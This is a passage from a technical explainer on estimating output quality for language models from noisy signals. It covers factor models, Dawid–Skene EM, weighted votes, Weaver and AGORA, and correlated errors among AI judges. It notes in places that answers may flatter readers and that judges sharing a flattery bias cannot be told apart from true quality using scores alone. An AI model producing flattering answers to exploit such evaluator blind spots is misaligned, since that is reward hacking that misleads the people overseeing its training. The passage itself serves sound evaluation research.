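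Ahn tested the same trade-off on AI judges. Five judges scored 1,600 news summaries, 360 dialogue replies and 19,725 translated segments. Ahn compared the plain mean of their scores with a mean weighted by each judge's reliability, which was estimated from the scores alone, and used human ratings only to check the results. The weighted mean had a higher rank correlation with the human ratings than the plain mean did, at 0.556 versus 0.521 on the summaries, 0.705 versus 0.672 on the replies and 0.426 versus 0.416 on the translations.

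The weighted score kept its advantage in samples of only 50 summaries, at 0.550 against 0.526. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters' rule than it appears, because more than half of the gain remained when Ahn trusted all the judges equally and kept the rest of the model, which allows for lenient judges and judges who use only part of the scale. Ahn had also deliberately chosen an uneven set of judges. Across 30 random sets of five judges, again with 50 outputs, the weighted score led by only 0.008 on summaries and 0.003 on replies, and it tied on translations.

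Weighting tended to help more when the judges agreed with one another less evenly. To measure this unevenness, Ahn computed each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The rank correlation between this ratio and the gain from weighting was 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on replies. The benefit was clearer when Ahn added judges who answered at random. With up to eight of them, the plain mean on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while the weighted score stayed above 0.54.

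A developer can calculate Ahn's ratio before paying for any labels. If the signals agree with one another about equally, averaging them is sensible. If one is clearly weaker, reducing its weight or dropping it is sensible, even when the exact weights are uncertain. In the running example, dropping usage and averaging the other two gives more than half of the possible improvement over the plain average.

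### Weak signals and impossible answers

The three-signal formula divides by a correlation, so its estimate is unstable when that correlation is small. If usage had a loading of 0.1 instead of 0.4, it would correlate at 0.07 with the human rating and 0.08 with the reward model. With 500 outputs, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.045. By chance, a sample could easily give 0.06 and 0.10, which would put the human rating's reliability at 0.34, or 0.09 and 0.06, which would put it at 0.84.

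Ordinary confidence intervals fail in this situation because, as Cox explains, the usual t-tests and Wald tests, which rely on an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, are invalid when loadings are close to zero. More robust methods test each candidate set of loadings against the observed correlations and keep every set that is compatible with them. The resulting range may be very wide, but *Weak Identification with Bounds in a Class of Minimum Distance Models* (2020) shows that limits remain even when one loading is exactly zero. For example, if the third signal's loading is zero, the correlation of 0.56 still implies that the human rating's reliability is at least 0.31, because the reward model's loading can't exceed 1.

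Estimates often exceed that limit. In the original example, the reward model's estimated loading exceeds 1 whenever the sample correlation between the human rating and usage falls below the product of the other two correlations, which is about 0.18. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens in about 10% of samples of 100 outputs, but in only about 0.2% of samples of 500. A loading above 1 implies a negative error variance, which is impossible. Statisticians call an error variance estimated at zero or below a *Heywood case*.

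van Bork (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, offers another way to see it. In a one-factor model, holding the other signals constant weakens the correlation between two signals but never removes it. With the reward model held constant, the correlation between the human rating and usage should shrink from 0.28 to 0.13. The impossible loading appears when it drops below zero in the sample.

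A common fix is to set the negative variance to zero. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* does this for its wind errors and attributes the negative values to small-sample noise. This is a poor idea when the variance will determine a signal's weight, which is proportional to λ/ψ, because a ψ of zero gives the reward model all the weight and the combined score a supposed reliability of 1. Removing the signal may not help either, because the problem often moves to one of the remaining signals (Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki, 2025, *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis*).

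Sterzinger and colleagues recommend a penalty instead. A standard fit chooses the loadings and error variances that make the data most likely. The penalised fit subtracts a term from the log-likelihood that grows without limit as any error variance approaches zero. For standardised signals, one version of this term is proportional to the sum of 1/ψ over the signals, where ψ is a signal's error variance. Too strong a penalty biases the loadings in small samples, so they scale it to make its influence fade as data accumulate.

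Some Heywood cases would occur even with unlimited data. If the human rating and the reward model correlated at 0.90 and the other two correlations stayed the same, the reward model's squared loading would be 1.03 however many outputs the developer collected. *Heywood cases in unidimensional factor models and item response models* (2021) makes the same point about yes-or-no data, where a larger sample helps only if the true correlations don't already imply an impossible value. A negative variance that persists as the sample grows is therefore a reason to doubt the model, and the first thing to suspect is an error that two signals share.

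### Reporting the uncertainty of one output

A reliability of 0.75 describes a whole set of outputs, and the estimate for a single output can still be imprecise. The variance of its error is 1 divided by the same denominator, 1/3.93, so the standard error is about 0.50. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average on all three signals has an estimated quality of about 1.0, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 (average) to 2 if quality and the errors are normal.

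A probability is easier to use when choosing between two answers. If their estimates differ by half a unit and have independent errors, the answer with the higher estimate is truly better about 76% of the time. With a gap of one unit, this rises to 92%.

These intervals treat the loadings as known. To include their uncertainty, a developer can *bootstrap* by drawing outputs from the data at random, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, then refitting the model and recalculating the estimate for the answer in question. The developer repeats this many times and adds the variance of the resulting estimates to the 1/3.93. In the unlucky sample described earlier, a developer who skipped this step would have reported a standard error of 0.36 instead of 0.50.

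The linear model also gives every output the same standard error, even when the signals contradict each other. Take an answer that scores 2 on the human rating, 1 on the reward model and −2 on usage. Its estimate is also about 1.0, with the same interval of 0 to 2. If the model were right, only about one output in a hundred would have scores this unusual. The mismatch may mean that the answer flatters its readers, that someone logged the usage wrongly, or that the model doesn't suit this kind of prompt, and the interval accounts for none of these. It would be sensible to report a measure of disagreement beside the estimate and have a person review the answers whose signals disagree most.

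*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) builds such a warning for AI judges that choose between two options. It fits a latent measurement model to the probabilities the judges assign to each verdict under deliberately varied conditions. It then combines three warning signs: the judges' uncertainty, a cross-entropy measure from the fitted model, and how much the verdict changes with the conditions. A developer could use the resulting risk ranking to decide which verdicts to check first, but it doesn't replace a margin of error on quality.

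## Estimating quality from votes and comparisons

Many signals are votes or comparisons rather than scores on a scale. For example, an AI judge approves or rejects an answer, a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a rater picks the better of two responses. The linear model suits such data poorly because a vote's error depends on the answer's true quality, since a rater can only underrate a good answer and overrate a bad one. Statisticians therefore treat quality as a hidden label, such as "good" or "bad", and estimate how often each rater gets it wrong.

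### A hidden label and an error table for each rater

The standard model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* by Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to know how often doctors make mistakes in patient records when nobody has the right answers. In the original data, as described in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), several anaesthetists read standard forms on 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale.

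The Dawid–Skene model gives every rater an error table, with one row for each true label. The row shows how often the rater gives each verdict to items with that label. A lenient AI judge might have this table, which roughly matches the judges of programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus*:

| True label | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 96% | 4% |
| Bad | 75% | 25% |

If half the answers are good, this judge is right 60.5% of the time, but nearly all its errors go in one direction.

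The model assumes conditional independence. It also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for all items with the same true label, so every bad answer is equally likely to fool that rater.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the error tables by counting, and if we knew the tables, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label. We know neither, so the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

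Suppose three raters vote on a large set of answers, half of which are good. All three agree on 43.5% of the answers. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 16.5%, rater 2 on 18.5% and rater 3 on 21.5%. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each rater is equally accurate on good and bad answers.

1. **Guess the labels.** Take the majority verdict on each answer as its provisional label.
2. **Estimate the error rates (the maximisation step).** Rater 1 sided with the majority on 83.5% of answers, so the first estimate of that rater's accuracy is 0.835. The others get 0.815 and 0.785. These figures are too high because each rater's own vote helped decide the majority.
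3. **Recalculate the labels (the expectation step).** Use the error rates to compute the probability of each label for each answer. An answer that only rater 1 rejected is now good with a probability of 0.76, where the majority vote had treated it as certainly good.
4. **Repeat from step 2 with fractional counts.** That answer adds 0.76 to rater 1's errors and 0.24 to rater 1's correct votes. The new accuracies are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.73.

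Further rounds bring the estimates to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here rater 3's estimate is still 0.71 after four rounds.

In general, the expectation step uses the formula

$$P(z=k\mid y_1,\dots,y_J)=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_j}}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_j\theta_{j,m,y_j}}$$

Here z is the true label, π_k is the share of items with label k, and θ, an entry in rater j's error table, is the probability that the rater gives verdict y_j to an item with label k. Multiplying the entries is valid only if the raters' errors are independent.

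Each round leaves the observed votes at least as likely under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, compared starting the algorithm from majority vote with starting it from a more elaborate method that has a mathematical guarantee. On five real crowdsourced datasets, the two versions had nearly the same error rates, and both always beat majority vote alone. On labels for bird species, the error fell from 24.1% with majority vote to 10.1% or 11.1%, depending on the starting point. On ratings of document quality, it fell only from 34.9% to about 30%.

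In a small sample, a rater may never confuse two particular grades, and EM may then estimate the probability of that confusion as exactly zero. A single vote from that rater would then rule out a grade completely, whatever the other raters said. Pullin and colleagues avoid this with a prior equivalent to adding roughly eight imaginary ratings to each row of the table, 60% of them correct.

### Accuracy from pairwise agreement

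With yes/no votes and symmetric errors, there is a shortcut. Code an approval as +1, a rejection as −1, and the true label Y in the same way. Rater j's vote is then Y × c_j, where c_j is +1 if the rater is right and −1 if wrong. The average of c_j is

$$a_j = 2\times\text{accuracy}_j-1,$$

which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rater.

Multiply the votes of raters 1 and 2. Since Y² is always 1, the truth drops out and only c₁c₂ remains. If the errors are independent, the mean of this product is m₁₂ = a₁a₂. The other two pairs give m₁₃ = a₁a₃ and m₂₃ = a₂a₃, so

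$$a_1^2=\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

This is the same as the three-signal formula for loadings, with a_j in place of the loading. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 65% of the answers and disagree on 35%, so their mean product is 0.30. The mean product is 0.24 for raters 1 and 3, and 0.20 for raters 2 and 3. Then a₁² = 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36, so a₁ is 0.6 and rater 1's accuracy is 0.80. Dividing 0.30 and 0.24 by 0.6 gives 0.5 for rater 2 and 0.4 for rater 3, or accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70. EM reached the same values.

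All three of these raters are right on 42% of answers, and exactly two are right on another 42.5%, so the majority is right 84.5% of the time. With more than three raters, Zhang and colleagues estimate each rater's accuracy using the two others whose agreement differs most from chance, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero.

The formula fails badly when errors are asymmetric. For example, if three judges have the lenient error table above and independent errors, each pair agrees 77% of the time, mostly because the judges approve nearly everything. The formula would then estimate their accuracy at 0.87, when it is actually 0.605. If half the answers are good, subtracting the product of the two judges' average votes from each pair's mean product corrects this. The mean product falls from 0.548 to 0.044, which gives the correct accuracy of 0.605.

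### Weighting the votes

The accuracies also determine how much each vote should count. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{votes})}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_j v_j\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Here π is the share of good answers, p_j is rater j's accuracy, and v_j is rater j's vote, coded ±1. The three weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85. If rater 1 approves an answer and the other two reject it, the sum is 1.39 − 1.10 − 0.85 = −0.56, so the probability that the answer is good is 0.36.

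With these weights, any two raters outvote the third, so weighting never changes the majority verdict, but it does show how much to trust that verdict. An answer that all three raters approve has a 97% chance of being good, while one approved over rater 1's objection has only a 64% chance. If only 20% of answers were good to begin with, the 64% would fall to 30%, and the answer would be judged bad despite the majority's approval.

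Weighting also changes verdicts when one rater is much better than the others. If rater 1's accuracy were 0.90, their weight would be 2.20, more than the other two weights combined, so the weighted vote would always follow rater 1. It would be right 90% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the majority vote.

When a rater's errors are asymmetric, its approvals and rejections need different weights. An approval from the lenient judge multiplies the odds that an answer is good by only 0.96/0.75 = 1.28, but a rejection divides them by 6.25. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that a weighted vote with accurate weights is the best possible rule if errors are independent, but describes that assumption as often implausible for AI judges.

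### When three raters are enough

Three raters can be enough even without the shortcut's assumption of symmetric errors. Three yes/no votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add to 1, so the data provide seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of good answers and two error rates for each rater. With two raters, the data provide only three free numbers for five unknowns.

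Counting isn't sufficient, however. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes/no variables. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, yet infinitely many solutions fit equally well. They build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that gives a condition that does guarantee a solution. For each rater, let I be the largest number such that any I rows of the error table are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With r possible labels, all positive in frequency, three conditionally independent raters identify everything if

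$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ \ge\ 2r+2.$$

For two labels, the right-hand side is 6. A rater whose votes depend at all on the truth has two different rows and contributes 2, so three such raters just meet the condition. If one of the three instead votes at random, that rater has two identical rows and contributes only 1, so the sum is 5 and the condition fails.

The theorem also covers finer grades. If quality has five levels, two raters who use five-point scales can contribute 5 each and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can contribute 2, which gives the required total of 12. With yes/no votes alone, Allman and colleagues show that seven raters suffice for five levels. These results hold for all but a vanishingly small set of error tables, and they assume that the developer knows the number of levels and has unlimited data. With limited data, a rater only slightly better than random may satisfy the condition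 and still give very unstable estimates.

Even then, the votes don't determine which hidden class is "good", just as correlations don't determine the signs of the loadings. In the running example, accuracies of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 produce the same mean products as 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, with every label reversed. This ambiguity, called *label swapping*, can be resolved only with an outside assumption, such as that most raters beat chance. Zhang and colleagues' shortcut algorithm assumes that the raters' average accuracy is above chance and flips all the estimates if the estimated average is below it. On a set of plausible but wrong answers that fool most raters, the algorithm would choose the reversed solution, and the mistake would not be detectable from more votes of the same kind.

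### Choosing among a hundred answers

Weaver applies this approach to best-of-n selection. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to write 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They scored the responses with 33 *verifiers*, all open reward models or AI judges. Weaver converts every score into a yes/no vote and discards the weakest verifiers. It then fits error rates to how often each pair of verifiers agrees, without assuming that errors are symmetric. Pairwise frequencies can't determine the share of correct responses, so Weaver estimates that share from labels for 1% of the data. Finally, it selects the response with the highest probability of being correct.

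| Method | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first response | 68.4% |
| Take the most common final answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver thus achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with perfect selection. Some of this came from having many verifiers, but in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Weaver also beat a plain average of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

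They also explored fitting a separate model to each level of difficulty, measured by the ratio of correct to incorrect responses. A developer without labels would not know that ratio, so they could not count on any gain from this step. The benchmarks also have definite right answers, so a hidden correct/incorrect label suits them better than tasks like advice or creative writing.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to verifiers making the same errors on hard questions.

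### Ratings on a small evaluation set

A full error table needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, it has 25 cells per judge, or 125 for five judges. With 50 summaries to rate, Ahn found that 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations. Ahn's AGORA needs only five parameters per judge because it uses the order of the grades. It models the probability that judge j gives an output of quality Q a rating of k or higher as

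$$P(\text{rating}_j\ge k\mid Q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_jQ-\beta_{jk})}}.$$

The sensitivity α_j acts as a loading. The four thresholds β_{jk} describe how the judge uses the scale, and a lenient judge has low thresholds.

On the full set of summaries in Ahn's test, Dawid–Skene matched AGORA, reaching a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings. On random samples of 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene's average correlation fell to 0.529, barely better than a plain mean, while AGORA's fell very little. On 50 translations, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the plain mean. In tests with 60 random sets of five judges, again on 50 outputs, AGORA beat Dawid–Skene in 98% of the sets on summaries and in all of them on dialogue.

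The comparison puts Dawid–Skene at some disadvantage, because the version Ahn tested treats the grades as unrelated categories, so rating a 5 as a 4 is no closer than rating it as a 1. Pullin and colleagues also describe a version that shares information between raters, which should need less data. Still, a developer with five-point ratings of a few hundred outputs has good reason to prefer an ordered model.

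Because AGORA keeps every sensitivity positive, it avoids label swapping but can only ignore a judge who is consistently wrong. Dawid–Skene could reverse that judge's votes and use them. When Ahn added two judges whose scores mirrored those of existing judges, AGORA's correlation on summaries fell by about 0.02.

### Comparisons by raters of unequal reliability

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, treats all raters alike. Giving each rater j a reliability α_j changes the formula to

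$$P_j(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A is one point better than B. A rater with reliability α = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with α = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with α = 0 picks it 50% of the time. Fitting the model to everyone's comparisons estimates the scores and the reliabilities together. A comparison then counts for more when it comes from a rater whose choices usually fit the overall ranking.

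The votes depend only on each judge's reliability, α, multiplied by the difference between the answers' scores. Doubling every α and halving every score does not change the predicted votes, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average α to 1. Reversing the sign of every α and every score does not change them either, which is another form of label swapping. If judges favour whichever answer comes first, the developer can add a term for this bias to each judge's formula and vary the order of the answers.

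*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind, BT-σ, to combine AI judges' judgments without human labels. On benchmarks for generated text, it consistently beat methods that average the judgments. The estimated reliabilities also correlated strongly with each judge's consistency, meaning how rarely the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and if several judges do this, the model may rate them as the most reliable.

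### Disagreement that is not error

All these models assume that there is one right answer for raters to find. Pullin and colleagues add that the true class must be meaningful and well defined. Factual claims usually meet this condition, but two careful people can prefer different answers because they want different things.

Suppose ten raters compare pairs of responses. In half the pairs, only one response is correct, and all ten raters choose it. In the other half, both are correct but one is shorter. Six raters always prefer the short one and four the long one. None of these choices is a mistake. Starting from majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model would treat "short" as the true answer in the second half and estimate that the four raters are right only 50% of the time. It would give their votes zero weight, even on the pairs where they always choose the correct response. It would also assign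 a probability near 1 to the short answer being better, although 40% of the raters disagree.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model hides the disagreement differently. It turns the 60–40 split into a 0.41-point lead for the short answer, the same result it would give if all ten raters had a slight, inconsistent preference for short answers. A model trained on that score would learn to write short answers for everyone.

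Asking the same people again helps to separate random slips from settled preferences, because only the slips should change from one occasion to the next. One of the anaesthetists in Dawid and Skene's data graded every form three times, several weeks apart. Checking whether dissenters agree with one another also helps. In the example, the four always agree about length, whereas raters with independent errors and an accuracy of 50% would agree only half the time.

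Neither check can distinguish a legitimate preference from a persistent bias, such as trusting any answer with references, because the distinction depends on how the developer has defined quality. If the raters' differences are legitimate, the developer can ask narrower questions that have one answer, such as whether a claim is true, and estimate preferences separately for each group of users. The developer then has to decide how much each group's preference should count. That decision is part of defining quality, like choosing the weight on brevity in a formative index, so it can't be derived from the votes.

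## Finding and modelling errors that signals share

The models in the last two sections assume conditional independence, meaning that signals' errors are independent given the true quality. Training signals for language models often violate this assumption. For instance, AI judges learn from much the same text, so they can make the same errors.

### What a shared error does to the estimate

The human rating, the reward model and the usage metric again have true loadings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, but this time the reward model learned from the same raters who supply the human rating. Both signals favour agreeable answers, so their errors have a covariance of 0.15, which raises the correlation between the two signals from 0.56 to 0.71. Usage still correlates at 0.28 with the human rating and at 0.32 with the reward model.

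A developer who assumes independent errors would put these figures into the three-signal formula:

$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{0.71\times 0.28}{0.32}=0.62$$

The human rating's loading comes out at 0.79 instead of 0.70, and the other results are wrong too.

| | Assuming independent errors | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of the human rating | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Loading of the reward model | 0.90 | 0.80 |
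| Loading of usage | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of the weighted score | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Standard error for one output | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The shared error lowers the true reliability from 0.75 to 0.69 but raises the estimated reliability to 0.86. If quality and the errors are normal, the developer's 95% intervals contain the true quality only about 80% of the time.

Better weights would hardly help. The developer's weights are 0.29, 0.67 and 0.06. The best possible weights, which take the shared error into account, are 0.25, 0.58 and 0.15, and they also give a reliability of 0.69. The human rating adds less information than it seems to because it shares some of the reward model's errors.

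With only three signals the fit is still perfect, so no test of fit can reveal the problem.

### Recovering the shared error from a fourth signal

The AI judge from the earlier example adds a fourth signal, with a loading of 0.6 and an error it shares with no other signal. It correlates at 0.42 with the human rating, 0.48 with the reward model and 0.24 with usage. The tetrad condition fails because 0.71 × 0.24 = 0.170, while the other two products are both 0.134. A large enough sample would show this difference.

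The developer can then estimate the shared error by calculating the loadings without the suspicious correlation between the human rating and the reward model. The other correlations give a squared loading of 0.28 × 0.42 / 0.24 = 0.49 for the human rating and 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64 for the reward model. The loadings are therefore 0.7 and 0.8, which imply a correlation of 0.56 between the two signals. The observed correlation is 0.71, so the remaining 0.15 is the covariance of their errors.

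This works only if the developer suspects the right pair. The same six correlations fit equally well if the human rating and the reward model have independent errors, while usage and the judge share an error covariance of 0.05. The human rating and the reward model would then have loadings of 0.79 and 0.90, and the best combination of all four signals would have a reliability of 0.87 instead of 0.74. The developer can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right, but could tell from an audit showing that the reward model learned from the raters.

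### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A large panel has too many pairs to examine one by one, so it helps to have a single measure of overlap. If J signals each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

With n independent signals it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of signals, a formula that comes from survey sampling:

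$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.44 are worth about two independent judges, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. Adding more judges with the same error correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. To calculate ρ, a developer needs reference labels for some outputs, because the judges' raw scores correlate partly through shared errors and partly because the judges all respond to true quality.

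In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine language-model judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and for AlphaNLI, they decided which of two hypotheses is right. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label served as the correct answer. The judges also chose the better response in each of 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed answers.

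| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. For the inference datasets, Kohli let these patterns vary with item difficulty, so difficulty alone doesn't explain most of the gap. The comparison with the best judge is less fair to the panel, because a developer needs the correct answers to know which judge is best.

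All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, on which accuracy fell to 63.1%.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

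More complex ways of combining the votes didn't close the gap either. Dawid–Skene did worse than the majority vote on MNLI, at 70.7%, and its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed about a tenth of the gap. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI, but this was a weak test because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights were nearly equal. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

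*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong on a Hugging Face question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. On Helm the average was 60%, against 33% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

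Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, this would rise to about 74%, while sharing a company would add only two percentage points. Two Helm models with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An audit that relies on public information about where models come from would miss such a pair.

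These shared errors also distort evaluations. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models against its answers. Wrong answers that matched the judge's earned credit, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. More accurate models lost marks on questions they got right and the judge got wrong.

Models also share errors on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, which is about the rate expected from 15 models guessing independently among four options.

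### When the reference labels are at fault

Some of this apparent correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose the reference score is q + η, where q is the true quality and η is noise, and judge j's score is q + e_j. Subtracting the reference score from the judge's score gives a measured error of e_j − η. Every judge's measured error contains the same −η, so the judges' errors will appear correlated even if they are independent.

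Noise in the reference can greatly inflate the measured correlation between judges' errors. If nine judges have independent errors with a variance of 1 and the reference has a noise variance of 0.5, the measured errors correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The developer would conclude that the nine judges were worth about 2.5 independent ones, the same figure Kohli found on AlphaNLI.

However, noisy labels are probably not the main explanation for Kohli's results. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, had the lowest effective number of the four datasets. Label errors could explain more of the finding that accurate models make similar mistakes. When an answer key is wrong, good models tend to agree on the right answer, so they are scored as sharing an error.

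The opposite problem affects Kohli's comparison with people. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, about twice as many as the nine AI judges were worth. But the majority of the human labels defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made could not count as an error.

### Why scores can't reveal an error common to all signals

In the four-signal example, the shared error showed up because only two signals had it. An error common to all of them leaves no such trace, and Afrin and Shihab have a short proof of this. They first put the judges on a common scale, so that each has a loading of 1. Leaving offsets aside, judge j's score for an output is q + e_j. Now take any function h that assigns a number to each output and averages zero over the outputs. It could be a measure of flattery. Define a new quality and new errors:

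$$q' = q + h,\qquad e'_j = e_j - h$$

Adding them gives

$$q' + e'_j = (q+h)+(e_j-h) = q+e_j,$$

so every score is exactly what it was before. Any statistic computed from the scores is also unchanged, whether it is a correlation, a tetrad product or a measure of disagreement. The scores therefore can't determine whether h belongs to quality or to the judges' errors. The argument extends to signals with unequal loadings if one subtracts λ_j h from signal j's error.

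Suppose three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 9. Its quality might be 8, with errors of 0, −1 and +1, or it might be 6, with flattery adding two points to every score.

The basic model requires errors to be uncorrelated with quality, which rules out many choices of h but not the ones that matter most. Suppose ten judges each have a loading of 0.5 on correctness and 0.3 on flattery, and the two traits are uncorrelated. The model is satisfied whether quality means correctness, which makes flattery a shared error, or the judges' particular mixture of correctness and flattery, which leaves no shared error.

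Every pair of these judges correlates at 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, so the scores pass every tetrad test. A one-factor model would estimate the reliability of the mean of the ten scores at 0.84, although its true reliability as a measure of correctness is 0.62. Adding more such judges would bring the estimated reliability closer to 1, but the true reliability could never exceed 0.74. Separating correctness from flattery requires an outside anchor, such as expert labels, or further assumptions about how errors behave.

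### Disagreement measures only the rest

Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a warning that a score is unreliable. To see what it measures, split each judge's error into a common part c and an individual part u_j, all independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement D as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have equal offsets,

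$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The common part appears in the error of the mean but not in the disagreement, because it moves all the scores together.

Two hypothetical panels each have four judges, and each judge has an error variance of 1. In the first panel, the judges share none of their errors, so their disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of their mean is 0.25. In the second, 60% of the error variance is shared, which lowers disagreement to 0.30 but raises the error variance of the mean to 0.70. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get a mean with nearly three times the error variance.

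Disagreement can also come from harmless differences in strictness. A judge who marks every answer to a coding prompt one point lower adds to the disagreement without changing which answer wins. Kohli's figures on dissent suggest that high disagreement is still a reasonable cue for human review. Low disagreement shows that the errors particular to each judge are small, but all the judges may still reward flattery.

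### Separating quality from shared biases with CARE

Further assumptions can sometimes do part of an anchor's work. *CARE* assumes that judges' scores depend on quality and on a few hidden biases, such as a liking for length, and that only some pairs of judges have additional links. It has two versions. One works with the relationships between pairs of judges and suits continuous scores that are roughly normal:

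1. **Compute the precision matrix.** This is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With normal scores, its entry for two judges is zero if they are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are held constant.
2. **Split the matrix in two.** Hidden factors that reach many judges leave a regular pattern across the whole matrix, which a *low-rank* matrix L can describe. Direct links between particular judges leave isolated entries, which go into a *sparse* matrix S, one that is mostly zeros.
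3. **Separate the factors.** The eigenvectors of L, which are its main directions of variation, give each factor's pattern of connections to the judges.
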